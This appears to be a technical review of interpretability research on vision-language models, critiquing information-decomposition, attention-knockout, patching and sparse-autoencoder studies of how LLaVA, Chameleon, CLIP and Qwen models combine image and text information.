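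The exclusive-or example, in which the question is whether a picture and a caption disagree, shows how much this matters. At the input, $S = 1$ and everything else is 0. Now let one layer of attention copy the picture's bit to the text positions, which work out the answer. The text summary then carries one bit, the image summary still carries none, and together they carry one:

$$R = 0, \qquad U_V = 0, \qquad U_L = 1, \qquad S = 0.$$

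The answer still depends on both sources, but the decomposition has gone from entirely synergistic to entirely language-unique. A model that successfully combines image and text will therefore show little synergy once it has combined them. Wu and colleagues interpret the low synergy as evidence against "emergent cross-modal fusion", but it can't be evidence against fusion.

Xiu and colleagues define the two sources by origin instead. They take the image and text vectors at the input, and estimate what the model predicts from one modality by replacing the other with noise. They also restrict $Y$ to a finite set of answer options. Across 26 models, including LLaVA-1.5, synergy was high on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, and on POPE, which checks whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture. The vision-unique part was consistently small, as in LLaVA's last layer, but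 here that means the image is of little use without the question. On a medical test and another test of false perceptions, synergy was lower and the language-unique part higher. The exclusive-or example predicts the contrast with Wu and colleagues' results, but the two studies also use different datasets, definitions and estimators, so the contrast can't be attributed entirely to origin versus position.

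This ambiguity doesn't affect measurements at LLaVA's image positions, because the image comes before the question and the causal mask prevents those positions from attending to the question. Any information they contain about the answer therefore came from the image.

Calling the last layer the "decision layer" is also a problem. The model predicts its answer from the final position only. At the last layer, the other question positions have at most one attention step left to influence that position, so the summary mostly describes hidden states that can hardly affect the answer.

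### Thirteen bits about yes or no

For a discrete answer, mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the answer:

$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) \leq H(Y).$$

The question about running women or men is a yes/no question, so its answer has an entropy of at most one bit, but its total in the table is 13.62 bits. The 24.54 bits of language-unique information in the comparison task would need at least $2^{24.54}$, or about 24 million, equally likely answers.

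Wu and colleagues call $Y$ discrete in the main text and describe it as the task label, but in the appendix they define it as the logit of the correct answer, the model's raw score for that answer before scores are converted into probabilities. A logit is continuous, so the one-bit ceiling doesn't apply. Under this definition, the bits describe how well each group of positions predicts the model's confidence in the right answer, since the model answers all the selected questions correctly. If awkward wording lowers that confidence, the wording counts as information about $Y$ even though it contains no information about the picture.

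The values are also implausibly high for a measure of confidence. For Gaussian variables, a prediction of $Y$ based on $I$ bits of information about it has an error with a standard deviation $2^{-I}$ times that of $Y$. In the comparison task the text summary carries $0.22 + 24.54 = 24.76$ bits, so it would have to predict the logit with an error of about one 28-millionth of the logit's standard deviation, which is about the limit of precision for 32-bit numbers. Wu and colleagues have only around 900 examples per task.

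The table doesn't follow the stated rule for redundancy either. If $R$ is the smaller of the two single-source values, then $U_V$ or $U_L$ must be exactly zero, but both are positive in five of the six rows. Take the question about the striated furniture. The text summary carries $7.74 + 15.40 = 23.14$ bits and the image summary $7.74 + 5.31 = 13.05$. With the same total of 31.99, the rule gives

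$$R = 13.05, \qquad U_V = 0, \qquad U_L = 10.09, \qquad S = 8.85.$$

The language-unique share falls from 48% to 32% and the synergistic share rises from 11% to 28%. This may be because the researchers calculated the parts separately for each dimension of the reduced vectors and added them up. Doing so would allow both unique parts to be positive and inflate the totals by counting the same information several times. The paper doesn't describe such a step.

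Another difficulty concerns the normalising flow. Wu and colleagues justify it with a theorem that an invertible transformation of a source leaves its mutual information with $Y$ unchanged. This is correct, but in the appendix the flow transforms the source and $Y$ together. Suppose that $Y = X + N$, where $N$ is independent noise. The transformation

$$(X, Y) \mapsto (X,\ Y - X) = (X, N)$$

is invertible, yet it turns two related variables into two independent ones, whose mutual information is zero. The theorem doesn't cover this procedure.

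The abstract contains a simpler mistake in putting synergy below 2%. In the table, synergy averages 1.28 of 22.28 bits, or 5.7%, and ranges from 2.5% to 11% across tasks. Someone may have misread 1.28 bits as 1.28%.

Wu and colleagues warn against relying on the absolute bit values, but the 82% is a ratio of those values. They report that the general pattern holds with other ways of pooling and other numbers of dimensions. In the furniture task, though, even the ranking changes under their own rule, with redundancy overtaking the language-unique part.

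### Cutting the route from image to question

To test the translation account causally, Wu and colleagues stopped the question positions of LLaVA-1.6-7B from attending to the image positions in all 32 layers. They predicted that the vision-unique part would grow, because visual evidence would stay at the image positions, and that synergy and the total would also grow. All three increased in two of the six tasks.

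The language-unique part provides the most obvious test, but none of these predictions concerns it. If it consists of translated visual evidence, it should shrink when the translation stops. It grew by 9.5% in the task with the dog (from 27.98 to 30.63 bits), by 7.7% for left-or-right questions and by 3.8% for the yes/no questions. It fell by 0.4 to 3.3% in the other three tasks.

Wu and colleagues explain the growth as compensation. They argue that when the normal route is blocked, the model expands its processing in language and needs more information in total to reach a decision. This doesn't explain how the question positions could get information about the dog's location.

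Image information might still reach the question tokens through relay tokens, which attend to the image and pass the information on. A LLaVA prompt usually contains text besides the question, such as a line break after the image. Wu and colleagues describe blocking only the question's direct attention to the image, and don't mention whether any other tokens came between the two. Salazar and colleagues suspected the same kind of leak in their own knockout experiments.

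Another explanation is that $Y$ itself changed. Wu and colleagues recalculated the decomposition for the modified runs, including those where the answer was now wrong. Without visual information about the dog, the model has to rely on the wording, which then predicts its confidence better than before, so the language-unique part would grow. Accuracy would help decide between these explanations, since it should fall if the model has lost the visual information but hold up if relays are at work. The table of knockout results doesn't include accuracy.

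In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, Zhang and colleagues blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. When they stopped the question positions from attending to the image in the first few layers, the probability fell by about 60% on average. Blocking around layer 10 reduced it by about 21% in four of the six tasks and by less in the other two.

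They then separated the parts of the image containing objects named in the question from the rest. The early drop came mostly from the rest of the image and the later one mostly from the named objects, so the question positions seem to receive general information about the scene first and the relevant details afterwards. Stopping the final position from attending to the image made little difference, except for a slight effect in the dog task. Blocking its attention to the question in the middle layers lowered the probability by up to about 30%. Three other LLaVA models, including a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, showed similar patterns.

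The sizes of the two drops don't measure how much information passes at each stage, because early damage has more layers to spread through. The experiment and the patching by Salazar and colleagues on spatial relations still support the idea that visual evidence moves to the text positions and reaches the answer from there. The experiment also makes the decomposition seem insensitive, because blocking nine layers in the larger model reduced the answer's probability by more than half, while blocking all 32 layers in the smaller one changed the language-unique part by less than 10%.

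Wu and colleagues conclude from their results that a better image encoder will have limited effect because the model compresses visual information early. That doesn't follow, since the model would translate better visual information early too. The gains from back-patching, which supplies more processed image states to early layers, suggest that a better encoder would help.

### Chameleon's end-of-image token

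LLaVA is an adapter model. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu et al., 2024) compares four such models with two native multimodal models, Chameleon and Emu3. In all six, a special token marks the end of the image. In Chameleon, much of the image information that reaches the text passes through this token's position.

Attention weights gave a first but misleading hint about where Chameleon-7B holds image information. In layers 2 to 6, the end token received 40 to 50% of the attention from text positions to the image part of the prompt. In the middle and final layers, the last image token received 66 to 86%. Serra and colleagues therefore also checked what the hidden states at these positions contained. For each of 10,000 animal photographs, they found the 30 others with the most similar hidden states at a given position and counted how many showed the same species. The share exceeded 0.4 for the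 end token but was close to zero for the last image token, which therefore reveals almost nothing about which animal is in the picture, despite the attention it receives.

They then blocked attention from the text to either the end token or all the image positions before it. The table shows scores on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, and on captions for MS-COCO photographs, scored by agreement with human captions.

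| Model | VQAv2: intact | End token blocked | Image positions blocked | Captions: intact | End token blocked | Image positions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
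| Janus-1.3B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| VILA-U-7B | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

In Chameleon-7B, blocking the text's attention to the end token does more damage than blocking its attention to every image position. When the text can't read the image directly, the end token can still collect information from the image and pass it on. A relay like this could have undermined the LLaVA knockout. Chameleon-34B also depends on the end token, and its caption score fell from 0.47 to 0.01 without it. Blocking the end token barely affects the adapter models, but they can no longer write captions when the text can't attend to the image positions.

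Blocking the end token removes 92% of Chameleon 7B's caption score, and blocking the image positions removes 44%. These losses add up to more than 100%, so they can't be read as the share of image information that passes through each route. The model seems to need both routes for good captions. On VQAv2, blocking the end token only halves the score, to 0.25. Some of that remaining score may come from guessing, because many questions about photographs have a likely answer even without the image. Serra and colleagues give no score for Chameleon without an image.

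The zeros for LLaVA and Janus on VQAv2 look too low, because a model that had only lost access to the image should still get some yes/no questions right, as Pixtral and VILA-U probably do. The knockout may have disrupted how the models write answers, as well as cutting off visual information. Serra and colleagues describe the knockout as setting attention weights to zero. If they did this after the weights had been scaled to sum to one, the attention blocks would also produce weaker outputs than usual, which could explain the disruption.

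Emu3 fits the pattern only in part. Serra and colleagues write that blocking the image positions hurts performance less than blocking the end token in both native models, but their results for Emu3 on VQAv2 show the reverse. The score is 0.42 with the image positions blocked and 0.48 with the end token blocked. Answering a question about a detail may depend more on individual image positions than captioning does.

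Patching provides the most direct evidence. Serra and colleagues paired 20 kinds of animal, such as a flamingo with a great grey owl. They ran the model on a picture of one animal, replaced the end token's hidden state at a single layer with the state from a picture of the other, and had the model complete "This animal is a". After the patch, Chameleon gave the other animal a higher probability than the pictured one in about 90% of cases, and Emu3 did so in about 75%. The patch had no effect in LLaVA. The test compares only the probabilities of the two animals, so it shows that the end token determines the identity of the main object, not that it contains the whole scene.

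Serra and colleagues suggest three causes for the gate: training a model to generate images, training it from scratch on both modalities, and using image tokens that encode local detail rather than meaning. Janus and VILA-U can generate images but have no gate, so image generation is not enough to produce one. The other two causes are hard to separate because both native models have both properties. The architecture does not make the gate necessary, since performance without the end token came close to normal after brief fine-tuning on 15,000 examples in which the text could not attend to that token.

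A single position with so much influence is awkward for any method that averages over positions, because the result of the decomposition would depend on whether the researcher counts that position as image or text. In Emu3, the end token would make up about a thousandth of the image average if counted with the 1,024 ordinary image tokens, but about a thirteenth of the text average if counted with a twelve-word question. In the second case, the visual information it carries could appear as "language-unique".

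### When the question comes before the picture

In all these experiments, the picture comes before the text. Some models also accept the question first, which lets the image positions attend to it. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) tests whether this changes what those positions hold. The experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, mostly with generated pictures of three coloured shapes, each covering a 4-by-4 block of image positions.

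The questions were about how many shapes had a certain colour or form, whether such a shape was present, or what was on one side of another shape. For each task, Song and colleagues trained linear probes on an object's image positions to predict whether the question was about that object. The probes did no better than chance in the early layers and became accurate in the middle and late ones. When the researchers replaced the question with an empty prompt, a description of all three shapes, or a description of shapes that weren't in the picture, the probes stayed at chance in every layer. So the accurate predictions depended on the question, and mentioning the objects was not enough.

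To test whether the model uses this information, they calculated the average difference between an object's hidden states when the question was about it and when it wasn't. They then added this vector to the image positions of one object or subtracted it from those of another. For example, if a picture had one green shape and Qwen was asked how many green shapes there were, adding the vector to a blue cross might make it answer "2". This changed the answer as intended in about 60% of counting cases and nearly all cases of the other two tasks, more often than random vectors of the same length did. Vectors from one task mostly worked on the others, but those from the spatial task did not work well on counting. The vectors also worked on 100 ordinary photographs.

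An intervention can turn a count from 1 to 0, or a "yes" into a "no", just by making the object unrecognisable, and large random vectors sometimes did this. Song and colleagues therefore excluded intervention strengths at which random vectors began to succeed. Making the model count a blue cross as green is stronger evidence, because damaging the cross would not normally increase the count.

The question also changed how strongly the image positions represented particular properties. Song and colleagues calculated a direction for each colour and shape from pictures without text. With a prompt to focus on shape, the hidden states moved further along the direction for the object's actual shape, and a prompt to focus on colour had the same effect for its colour. For questions about an object's position, this effect appeared several layers after probes could decode which object the question was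 about. The model may identify the relevant object first and then emphasise its properties.

They tested the importance of this later step by freezing the object's hidden states from a given layer onward. The model's confidence in the right colour and shape fell. But freezing stops all further processing at those positions, so the missing emphasis may not be what lowered the confidence. In a more specific test, they added or subtracted a colour or shape direction. This changed the model's confidence much more at the object in question than at another object in the same picture.

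These image positions contain information from text, so the label "vision-unique" would be as misleading for them as "language-unique" is for LLaVA's question positions. In the exclusive-or task, if the caption came before the picture, the model could compute at the image positions whether the two disagree. PID by position would then classify the whole answer as vision-unique, although the picture alone doesn't determine it.

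## Sparse autoencoders on representations shared by images and text

Researchers can't tell from a hidden state's position which modality its information came from, so they can use a sparse autoencoder to split the vector into features and check which inputs activate each one. Ideally, one feature would respond to both pictures of dogs and the word "dog", and another would respond only to blurred pictures. In practice, the autoencoder often learns one dog feature for pictures and another for text. Researchers disagree about whether this split comes from the model or from how they train the autoencoder.

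### What paired data can identify

Data alone do not determine which factors produced them. Suppose that every picture depends on two independent factors, such as brightness $s_1$ and size $s_2$, and that both follow the same bell-shaped distribution around zero. Now define

$$u = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

These two mixtures are also independent, have the same distribution and determine $s_1$ and $s_2$ completely. A process that starts from $u$ and $v$ can therefore generate the same pictures, with the same frequencies, as one that starts from brightness and size, so nobody can tell from the pictures which pair is the real one. Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved more generally that, without assumptions about the model and the data, no unsupervised method is guaranteed to recover the separate factors.

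A sparse autoencoder adds the assumption that only a few factors are active at once. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are usually zero, this assumption favours them over the mixtures $u$ and $v$, which are both non-zero whenever just one of the original factors is active. But sparsity may not be enough. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, point out that many dictionaries can explain the same data when an unknown non-linear process produced it, and that dictionaries trained with different random seeds often differ substantially.

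Pairs of images and captions provide more information. Suppose an image depends on shared content and on details such as lighting, while its caption depends on the same content and on word choice. If two encoders are trained to give matching outputs for each image and its caption, and to retain as much information as they can, those outputs should contain only the shared content. Daunhawer and colleagues (2023) proved that this training can recover the shared content, and Yao and colleagues (2024) extended the result to more than two partial views of the same thing. The proofs require, among other conditions, that a smooth, invertible process generates each view.

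Even then, the encoders recover the shared content only as a block. If that content consists of an animal and its colour, any invertible mixture of the two satisfies the theorems equally well. Pairing can justify a boundary between shared and modality-specific information, but it doesn't identify the individual concepts on either side. The boundary also depends on the captions. If they rarely mention the sky, the sky hardly counts as shared content, even if the model represents both the word and the sky's appearance.

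### The modality gap and split concepts

Most of these studies use CLIP and similar models, which have one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a single vector, called an embedding, and training makes the embeddings of matching images and texts more similar than those of mismatched ones. These models don't generate text, so findings about them may not apply to the hidden states of models such as LLaVA.

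Despite this training, the image embeddings and the text embeddings lie in separate regions of the space. Liang and colleagues described this in 2022, and researchers now call it the modality gap. According to Dhimoïla and colleagues, earlier work found that a linear classifier can separate the two groups perfectly. The training leaves room for such a gap because it only compares pairs with one another. Let $x$ be an image embedding and $y$ a text embedding, and add the same vector $c$ to every text embedding. If $c$ is orthogonal to all the image embeddings, then

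$$x \cdot (y + c) = x \cdot y.$$

All the text has moved away from the images, but every caption still ranks exactly where it did before. (This leaves out the step in which CLIP rescales each embedding to length one.)

Dictionaries trained on these embeddings tend to divide in the same way. A "modality dominance score" from 2024 sorts features into image-dominated, text-dominated and mixed ones by comparing how strongly they respond to each modality. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) calls a dictionary "modality-split" if no feature responds to both images and text. It cites several studies in which ordinary autoencoders came close to producing one.

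An autoencoder can split a concept even if it means the same thing in both modalities. Take the two directions from the first section's toy example, and let $\phi = (1, 0)$ stand for "dog" in image embeddings and $\psi = (0.6, 0.8)$ for "dog" in text embeddings. Their cosine is 0.6. The best single direction for both lies midway between them:

$$w = \frac{\phi + \psi}{\lVert \phi + \psi \rVert} \approx (0.89,\ 0.45).$$

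Both $\phi$ and $\psi$ have a dot product of $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$ with $w$, so a shared feature reconstructs each of them with a squared error of $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. With two features, the autoencoder can use $\phi$ for pictures and $\psi$ for text, and the error is zero. Each input activates only one feature in either case, so the sparsity constraint does not favour the shared feature. The constraint limits only how many features an input can activate, so the dictionary can contain two features for the same concept.

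### How far apart the directions are

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Same Concept, Different Directions* that sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP split a concept into separate image and text features. They prove that if the dictionary has room for two features per concept and each concept is rare, splitting every concept minimises the reconstruction error. A smaller dictionary forces the autoencoder to merge some directions, but it merges those that are close together, whatever they mean. If pictures of dogs are closer to pictures of wolves than to the word "dog", it will merge the directions for the two kinds of picture.

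To measure the directions, they trained one autoencoder on the embeddings of MS-COCO photographs and another on those of the captions. They calculated how strongly the activations of each image feature and each text feature correlate across matching photographs and captions, and used a high correlation as a sign that two features represent the same concept. They then measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the features' directions. In all four models tested, including CLIP and SigLIP2, the distances clustered well above zero, even for features with a correlation of at least 0.8. Larger versions of the models gave a similar result.

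For example, an image feature and a text feature that both responded to baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42. A pair of "policeman" features had a distance of 0.50. By the calculation above, replacing each pair with a single feature midway between them would leave errors of 0.21 and 0.25.

However, Lee and colleagues don't report the distance between matched features for two autoencoders trained on the same images with different random seeds. Those autoencoders would also learn somewhat different directions for baseball, so it's unclear how much of the 0.42 is due to the difference between images and text.

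They also prove that if there is a modality gap, at least one concept has different directions in images and text. The proof assumes that an image and its caption activate the same concepts with the same strengths, which rules out features that only one modality has. Suppose instead that a matching image and text have embeddings $a + p$ and $a + q$, where $a$ is the shared concept, $p$ appears in every image, $q$ appears in every text, and all three are orthogonal unit vectors. The cosine between the embeddings is $1/2$, which is a large gap, but the shared concept has the same direction in both. Dhimoïla and colleagues explain the gap in roughly this way.

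### One dictionary for both modalities

Kaushik and colleagues attribute the split largely to the training objective. They prove that if matching embeddings have a positive dot product, one can always convert a split dictionary into one in which every matching pair shares active features, with at most one more active feature per input. But the new dictionary may need an extra feature for every pair in the data, or up to 2.8 million for the pairs that Lee and colleagues used for training, and these features need not correspond to concepts. So although the split is avoidable, the theorem doesn't establish that a compact dictionary of shared concepts exists.

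Their method trains on matching pairs and adds a penalty for using different features. If $z_i$ and $w_i$ are the strengths of feature $i$ for the image and the text, the loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}.$$

In the dog example, two separate features have a penalty of $\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$ and no reconstruction error. One shared feature has a strength of 0.89 for both inputs, so its penalty is $\lambda\sqrt{0.8 + 0.8} \approx 1.26\lambda$, and the two errors add up to 0.4. The shared feature is cheaper once $\lambda$ exceeds

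$$\frac{0.4}{2 - 1.26} \approx 0.54.$$

Above about 1.26, the cheapest solution is to switch both features off and not represent the dog at all. Lee and colleagues derive these thresholds for any angle between the two directions. (Kaushik and colleagues also mask features at random during training, and subtract a different learned vector from each modality, which can absorb a constant offset.)

To evaluate a feature, they take the images and texts that activate it and use a separate encoder to compute the average similarity between the images and the texts. Strong activations get more weight, and a feature that responds to only one modality scores zero. They report that their method produces more multimodal features, fewer features that never activate, and better results on cross-modal tasks for CLIP and for CLAP, a similar model for audio and text. But the score doesn't measure how evenly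 a feature responds to the two modalities, so a feature that responds to 1,000 pictures of dogs and a single caption about a dog can score as high as one that responds to 1,000 of each.

Dhimoïla and colleagues instead assume that a concept shared by both modalities should have the same average squared strength, or "energy", in each. This condition is easy to test, but it doesn't quite define sharing. A real sky concept fails the test if captions mention the sky less often than pictures show it, and a feature that responds to dogs in pictures and cars in text could pass.

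Their training loss subtracts $\beta$ times the average cosine between the feature strengths of matching images and texts. In the dog example, this cosine is 0 for two separate features and 1 for a shared one, so merging would lower the loss only if $\beta$ were above 0.4. They set $\beta$ to about 0.0001. Unless their reconstruction error is on a very different scale, this term is far too weak to merge directions this far apart. It probably mainly affects which dictionary is chosen among those that reconstruct the data almost equally well.

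On artificial data where the shared concepts had identical directions in both modalities, the penalty reduced the distance between the learned features and the true ones from 0.396 to 0.184, and raised a score for how well their activations matched from 0.29 to 0.52. Where the directions differed, the distance was about 0.19 with or without the penalty. The ordinary autoencoder therefore did worse when the directions were identical than when they differed, so differing directions cannot explain its poor result. In Lee and colleagues' own artificial data, however, a shared autoencoder did well when the directions were identical.

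Dhimoïla and colleagues then applied the method to six models, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP. They report that the features active in both modalities account for all the similarity between matching pairs. Removing the features active in only one modality closed the gap without harming performance, whereas most earlier attempts made the embeddings less useful. These results contradict Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), who attributed the connection between modalities to features that respond to only one.

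The removal test is good evidence that this dictionary's one-modality features aren't needed for matching images with text. If they had been the image and text halves of the same concepts, removing them should have damaged the matching. But this dictionary was trained to favour shared features, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary dictionary has the same structure.

### Two dictionaries, matched afterwards

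Lee and colleagues avoid the compromise between directions by training a separate autoencoder for each modality. They then pair image features with text features using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total correlation. Paired features get the same number in both dictionaries, and all feature directions stay the same.

They compared the methods on CLIP, giving each the same total number of parameters. After training the methods on the 2.8 million pairs, they used only the feature strengths to rank MS-COCO captions for each image and images for each caption. They also tested whether the feature strengths could be used to classify pictures from ImageNet, a standard set with 1,000 categories.

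| Method | Reconstruction error | Right caption first | Right image first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One autoencoder | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| One, with equal-energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| One, with group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Two, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Two, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

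The group-sparse penalty increases the reconstruction error by about a sixth, as would be expected if it forces different directions into one feature. The equal-energy penalty has little effect, which is consistent with its very small weight. Splitting the ordinary autoencoder in two hardly improves reconstruction, probably because the unsplit autoencoder had already learned separate features for images and text.

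Matching afterwards is clearly better at finding captions and images in this comparison, but the advantage depends on the model. In the largest OpenCLIP model that Lee and colleagues tested, it put the right caption first 27.4% of the time, against 26.5% for a single ordinary autoencoder. On ImageNet, the group-sparse penalty did better in six of the seven configurations, and in the largest OpenCLIP model it scored 53.9% against 42.4%. Lee and colleagues describe this baseline as an added loss and don't mention the random masking, so they may not have tested Kaushik and colleagues' full method. The table also omits scores for the original embeddings, which would show how much information each dictionary loses.

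Matched features do not necessarily represent a shared concept. If there are enough text features, the algorithm gives every active image feature a partner, even an image feature for a detail that no caption mentions. The correlation between two matched features is better evidence of a shared concept than their having the same number.

Lee and colleagues also used the matching to edit image embeddings. For each of 80 kinds of object, they found the text feature most associated with the object and added the direction of the matching image feature to the embeddings of 100 pictures without the object. The other pictures nearest to the edited embeddings contained the object more often than with the competing methods. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that a pairing found through captions can predict the effect of changing an image embedding.

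### Grouping the parts of an image

A generative model represents a picture with vectors at hundreds of positions instead of a single vector. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained autoencoders on both image and text positions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They noticed that a feature for a park bench might also respond to patches of grass, and suspected that such noisy visual features make it harder to align images with text.

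Their remedy is to divide each image into regions and encourage every feature to keep to one of them. A clustering algorithm groups image positions that attend strongly to each other and lie close together. For region $g$ and feature $j$, let $s_j^g$ be the square root of the number of positions in the region where the feature is active. With $N$ features and $G$ regions, the training loss gains two penalties:

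$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{es}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \Big(\sum_g s_j^g\Big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{gs}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g \sum_j s_j^g.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{es}}$ discourages a feature from spreading over several regions. A feature active at four positions in one region contributes $(\sqrt{4})^2 = 4$ to the sum. If the four positions are split evenly between two regions, it contributes $(\sqrt{2} + \sqrt{2})^2 = 8$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gs}}$ encourages the positions in a region to use the same features. One feature that covers four positions adds $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four features that each cover one position add 4 in total.

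Liao and colleagues measured how well each feature's active positions overlap with the best-matching region, on a scale from 0 to 1. In layer 15, the overlap rose from 0.516 to 0.594. The autoencoder used 180 to 215 active features per position instead of 256, and still explained over 99% of the variance in the hidden states. However, the test regions come from the same clustering method as the training regions, so the higher overlap mostly shows that the penalty worked as intended. A test against outlines drawn by people would show whether the features fit real objects.

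By one of their measures, however, the full method makes features less consistent within a region than an ordinary autoencoder does. The score for how consistently the positions in a region activate the same features was 0.199 without either penalty, 0.211 with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gs}}$ alone, and 0.153 with both.

The claim about shared concepts relies on an automated check. One language model described the image regions that activated each feature. Another summarised those descriptions, summarised the text, and judged whether the two summaries agreed. The table shows the results for the ordinary and the structured autoencoder. Liao and colleagues report the two middle columns, and the last column is the product of those two.

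| Layer | Features with a meaning in both modalities | Of these, meanings agree | Features whose meanings agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% → 72.1% | 29.4% → 33.7% | 22.7% → 24.3% |
| 10 | 77.0% → 48.2% | 32.7% → 36.6% | 25.2% → 17.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% → 40.4% | 32.2% → 34.8% | 21.9% → 14.1% |
| 20 | 65.6% → 54.9% | 30.8% → 31.9% | 20.2% → 17.5% |

Liao and colleagues emphasise that the meanings agree more often in all four layers. But this rate covers only features that respond to both modalities, and the structured autoencoder has far fewer of those. As a share of all features with a recognisable meaning, those with one consistent meaning across modalities became rarer in three of the four layers. The penalties may have turned many inconsistent features into image-only ones, which would reduce inconsistency in the dictionary without creating new shared concepts.

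### Changing two sets of features together

If features are separate parts of a model's computation, it should be possible to change two sets of them at once and get roughly the sum of their effects. For sets $P$ and $G$, with $\Delta$ for the change in accuracy when all features in a set change by the same factor, the test is whether

$$\Delta(P \cup G) - \Delta(P) - \Delta(G)$$

is close to zero. A large negative value would mean that the two sets interfere with each other.

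*Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports strong interference in Qwen3-VL-8B. The main benchmark consists of generated pictures of coloured shapes on a 4-by-4 grid, with seven types of question, such as counting, comparison and completing a pattern. Zhou trained an autoencoder with 32,768 features on layer 21 of 36, where a probe identified the type of question with 99.4% accuracy. The "pattern" set contains features more active for one type of task than for the others, and the "global" set contains features more active for complex reasoning than for plain captioning.

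Zhou then scaled the features at the image positions, by a factor of 2 for the pattern set and 0.5 for both sets together. These factors change the hidden states by about the same amount overall. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the share of answers that changed in brackets. The other benchmarks use the features found on the generated pictures, with 1,500 questions each.

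| Benchmark | Pattern set, factor 2 | Both sets, factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | +0.22 (10.4%) | −2.33 (14.4%) |
| NLVR2 (statements about two photographs) | +2.54 (4.8%) | −6.29 (6.7%) |
| VSR (statements about photographs) | +1.37 (11.5%) | −4.53 (14.2%) |
| SNLI-VE (does the picture support a sentence?) | −0.33 (5.4%) | −3.18 (11.3%) |
| CLEVR (questions about rendered objects) | +1.53 (21.5%) | −2.68 (22.4%) |

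The benefit on the generated pictures could easily be due to chance. By the calculation used for back-patching, if 10% of 1,500 answers change at random, the net change has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The NLVR2 results are much too large to be explained this way. On the generated pictures, three other models lost 1.8 to 2.7 points when Zhou scaled both sets, and two of them gained about 0.6 points when only the pattern set was scaled.

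Zhou concludes that the features don't combine, but the two columns differ in more than the number of sets. The paper gives the intervention as

$$h' = h + \sum_{j \in S} (\lambda - 1)\, z_j f_j,$$

where $S$ is the chosen set, $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, $f_j$ is its direction, and $\lambda$ is the factor. A factor of 2 doubles the features and a factor of 0.5 halves them. If doubling useful features raises accuracy, halving them should lower it, even if they combine perfectly.

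In the main run on the generated pictures, doubling the pattern set added 1.03 points and halving both sets subtracted 1.67. If the effects add up and halving a set loses half as many points as doubling it gains, then $-\tfrac{1}{2}(1.03 + g) = -1.67$, where $g$ is the gain from doubling the global set alone. So $g$ would be about 2.3 points, which is quite possible. Zhou's tables can't rule this out because they contain no result for the global set alone.

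The formula also may not describe what Zhou ran. In tests on layer 10, a factor of 1, which should leave the model unchanged, lowered accuracy by 16.0 points and changed 33% of the answers. The code may have replaced the hidden state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, or the factor may have multiplied an added vector, in which case 0.5 would strengthen the features after all. These possibilities have different implications for interference, and the published results don't show which is right.

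Accuracy fell by 1.67 points with the chosen features and by 0.67 points with shuffled feature sets, but 14.73% of answers changed in both cases. The extra instability therefore isn't specific to the chosen features. Zhou also describes this control inconsistently, in one place as shuffling features within the combined set, which would leave that set unchanged, and in another as choosing random features.

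Setting the pattern features to zero changed 57% of the answers, and setting both sets to zero changed 77%. This suggests that the model relies heavily on these features, although Zhou gives no figure for zeroing equally active random features.

Zhou's explanation is that the two sets point in opposing directions and cancel out, which leaves mostly noise. Their average contributions have a cosine of −0.33. If both have length 1, their sum has length

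$$\sqrt{1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.33} \approx 1.16,$$

so it is longer than either of them alone. Zhou also notes that 45% of the feature pairs across the two sets have a negative cosine, but for random directions one would expect about half.

The results also do not support Zhou's claim that interference is greatest in layers 18 to 23. The paper gives results for the combined sets only at layer 21, and the damage in the tests on layer 10 was far greater. A convincing experiment would scale each set alone and then both together, all by the same factor, in several layers.

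### What a modality label establishes

Dhimoïla and colleagues distinguish between the inputs that activate a feature and the information it carries. Labels such as "shared" and "image-only" are normally based on the inputs. An image-only feature could represent something found only in images, such as how a photograph was cropped. It could also be an offset present in all images, one half of a concept split between two features, or a concept that the captions rarely mention. To tell these apart, one can check whether a text feature is active for the matching captions, and whether removing the image feature makes it harder to match images with text.

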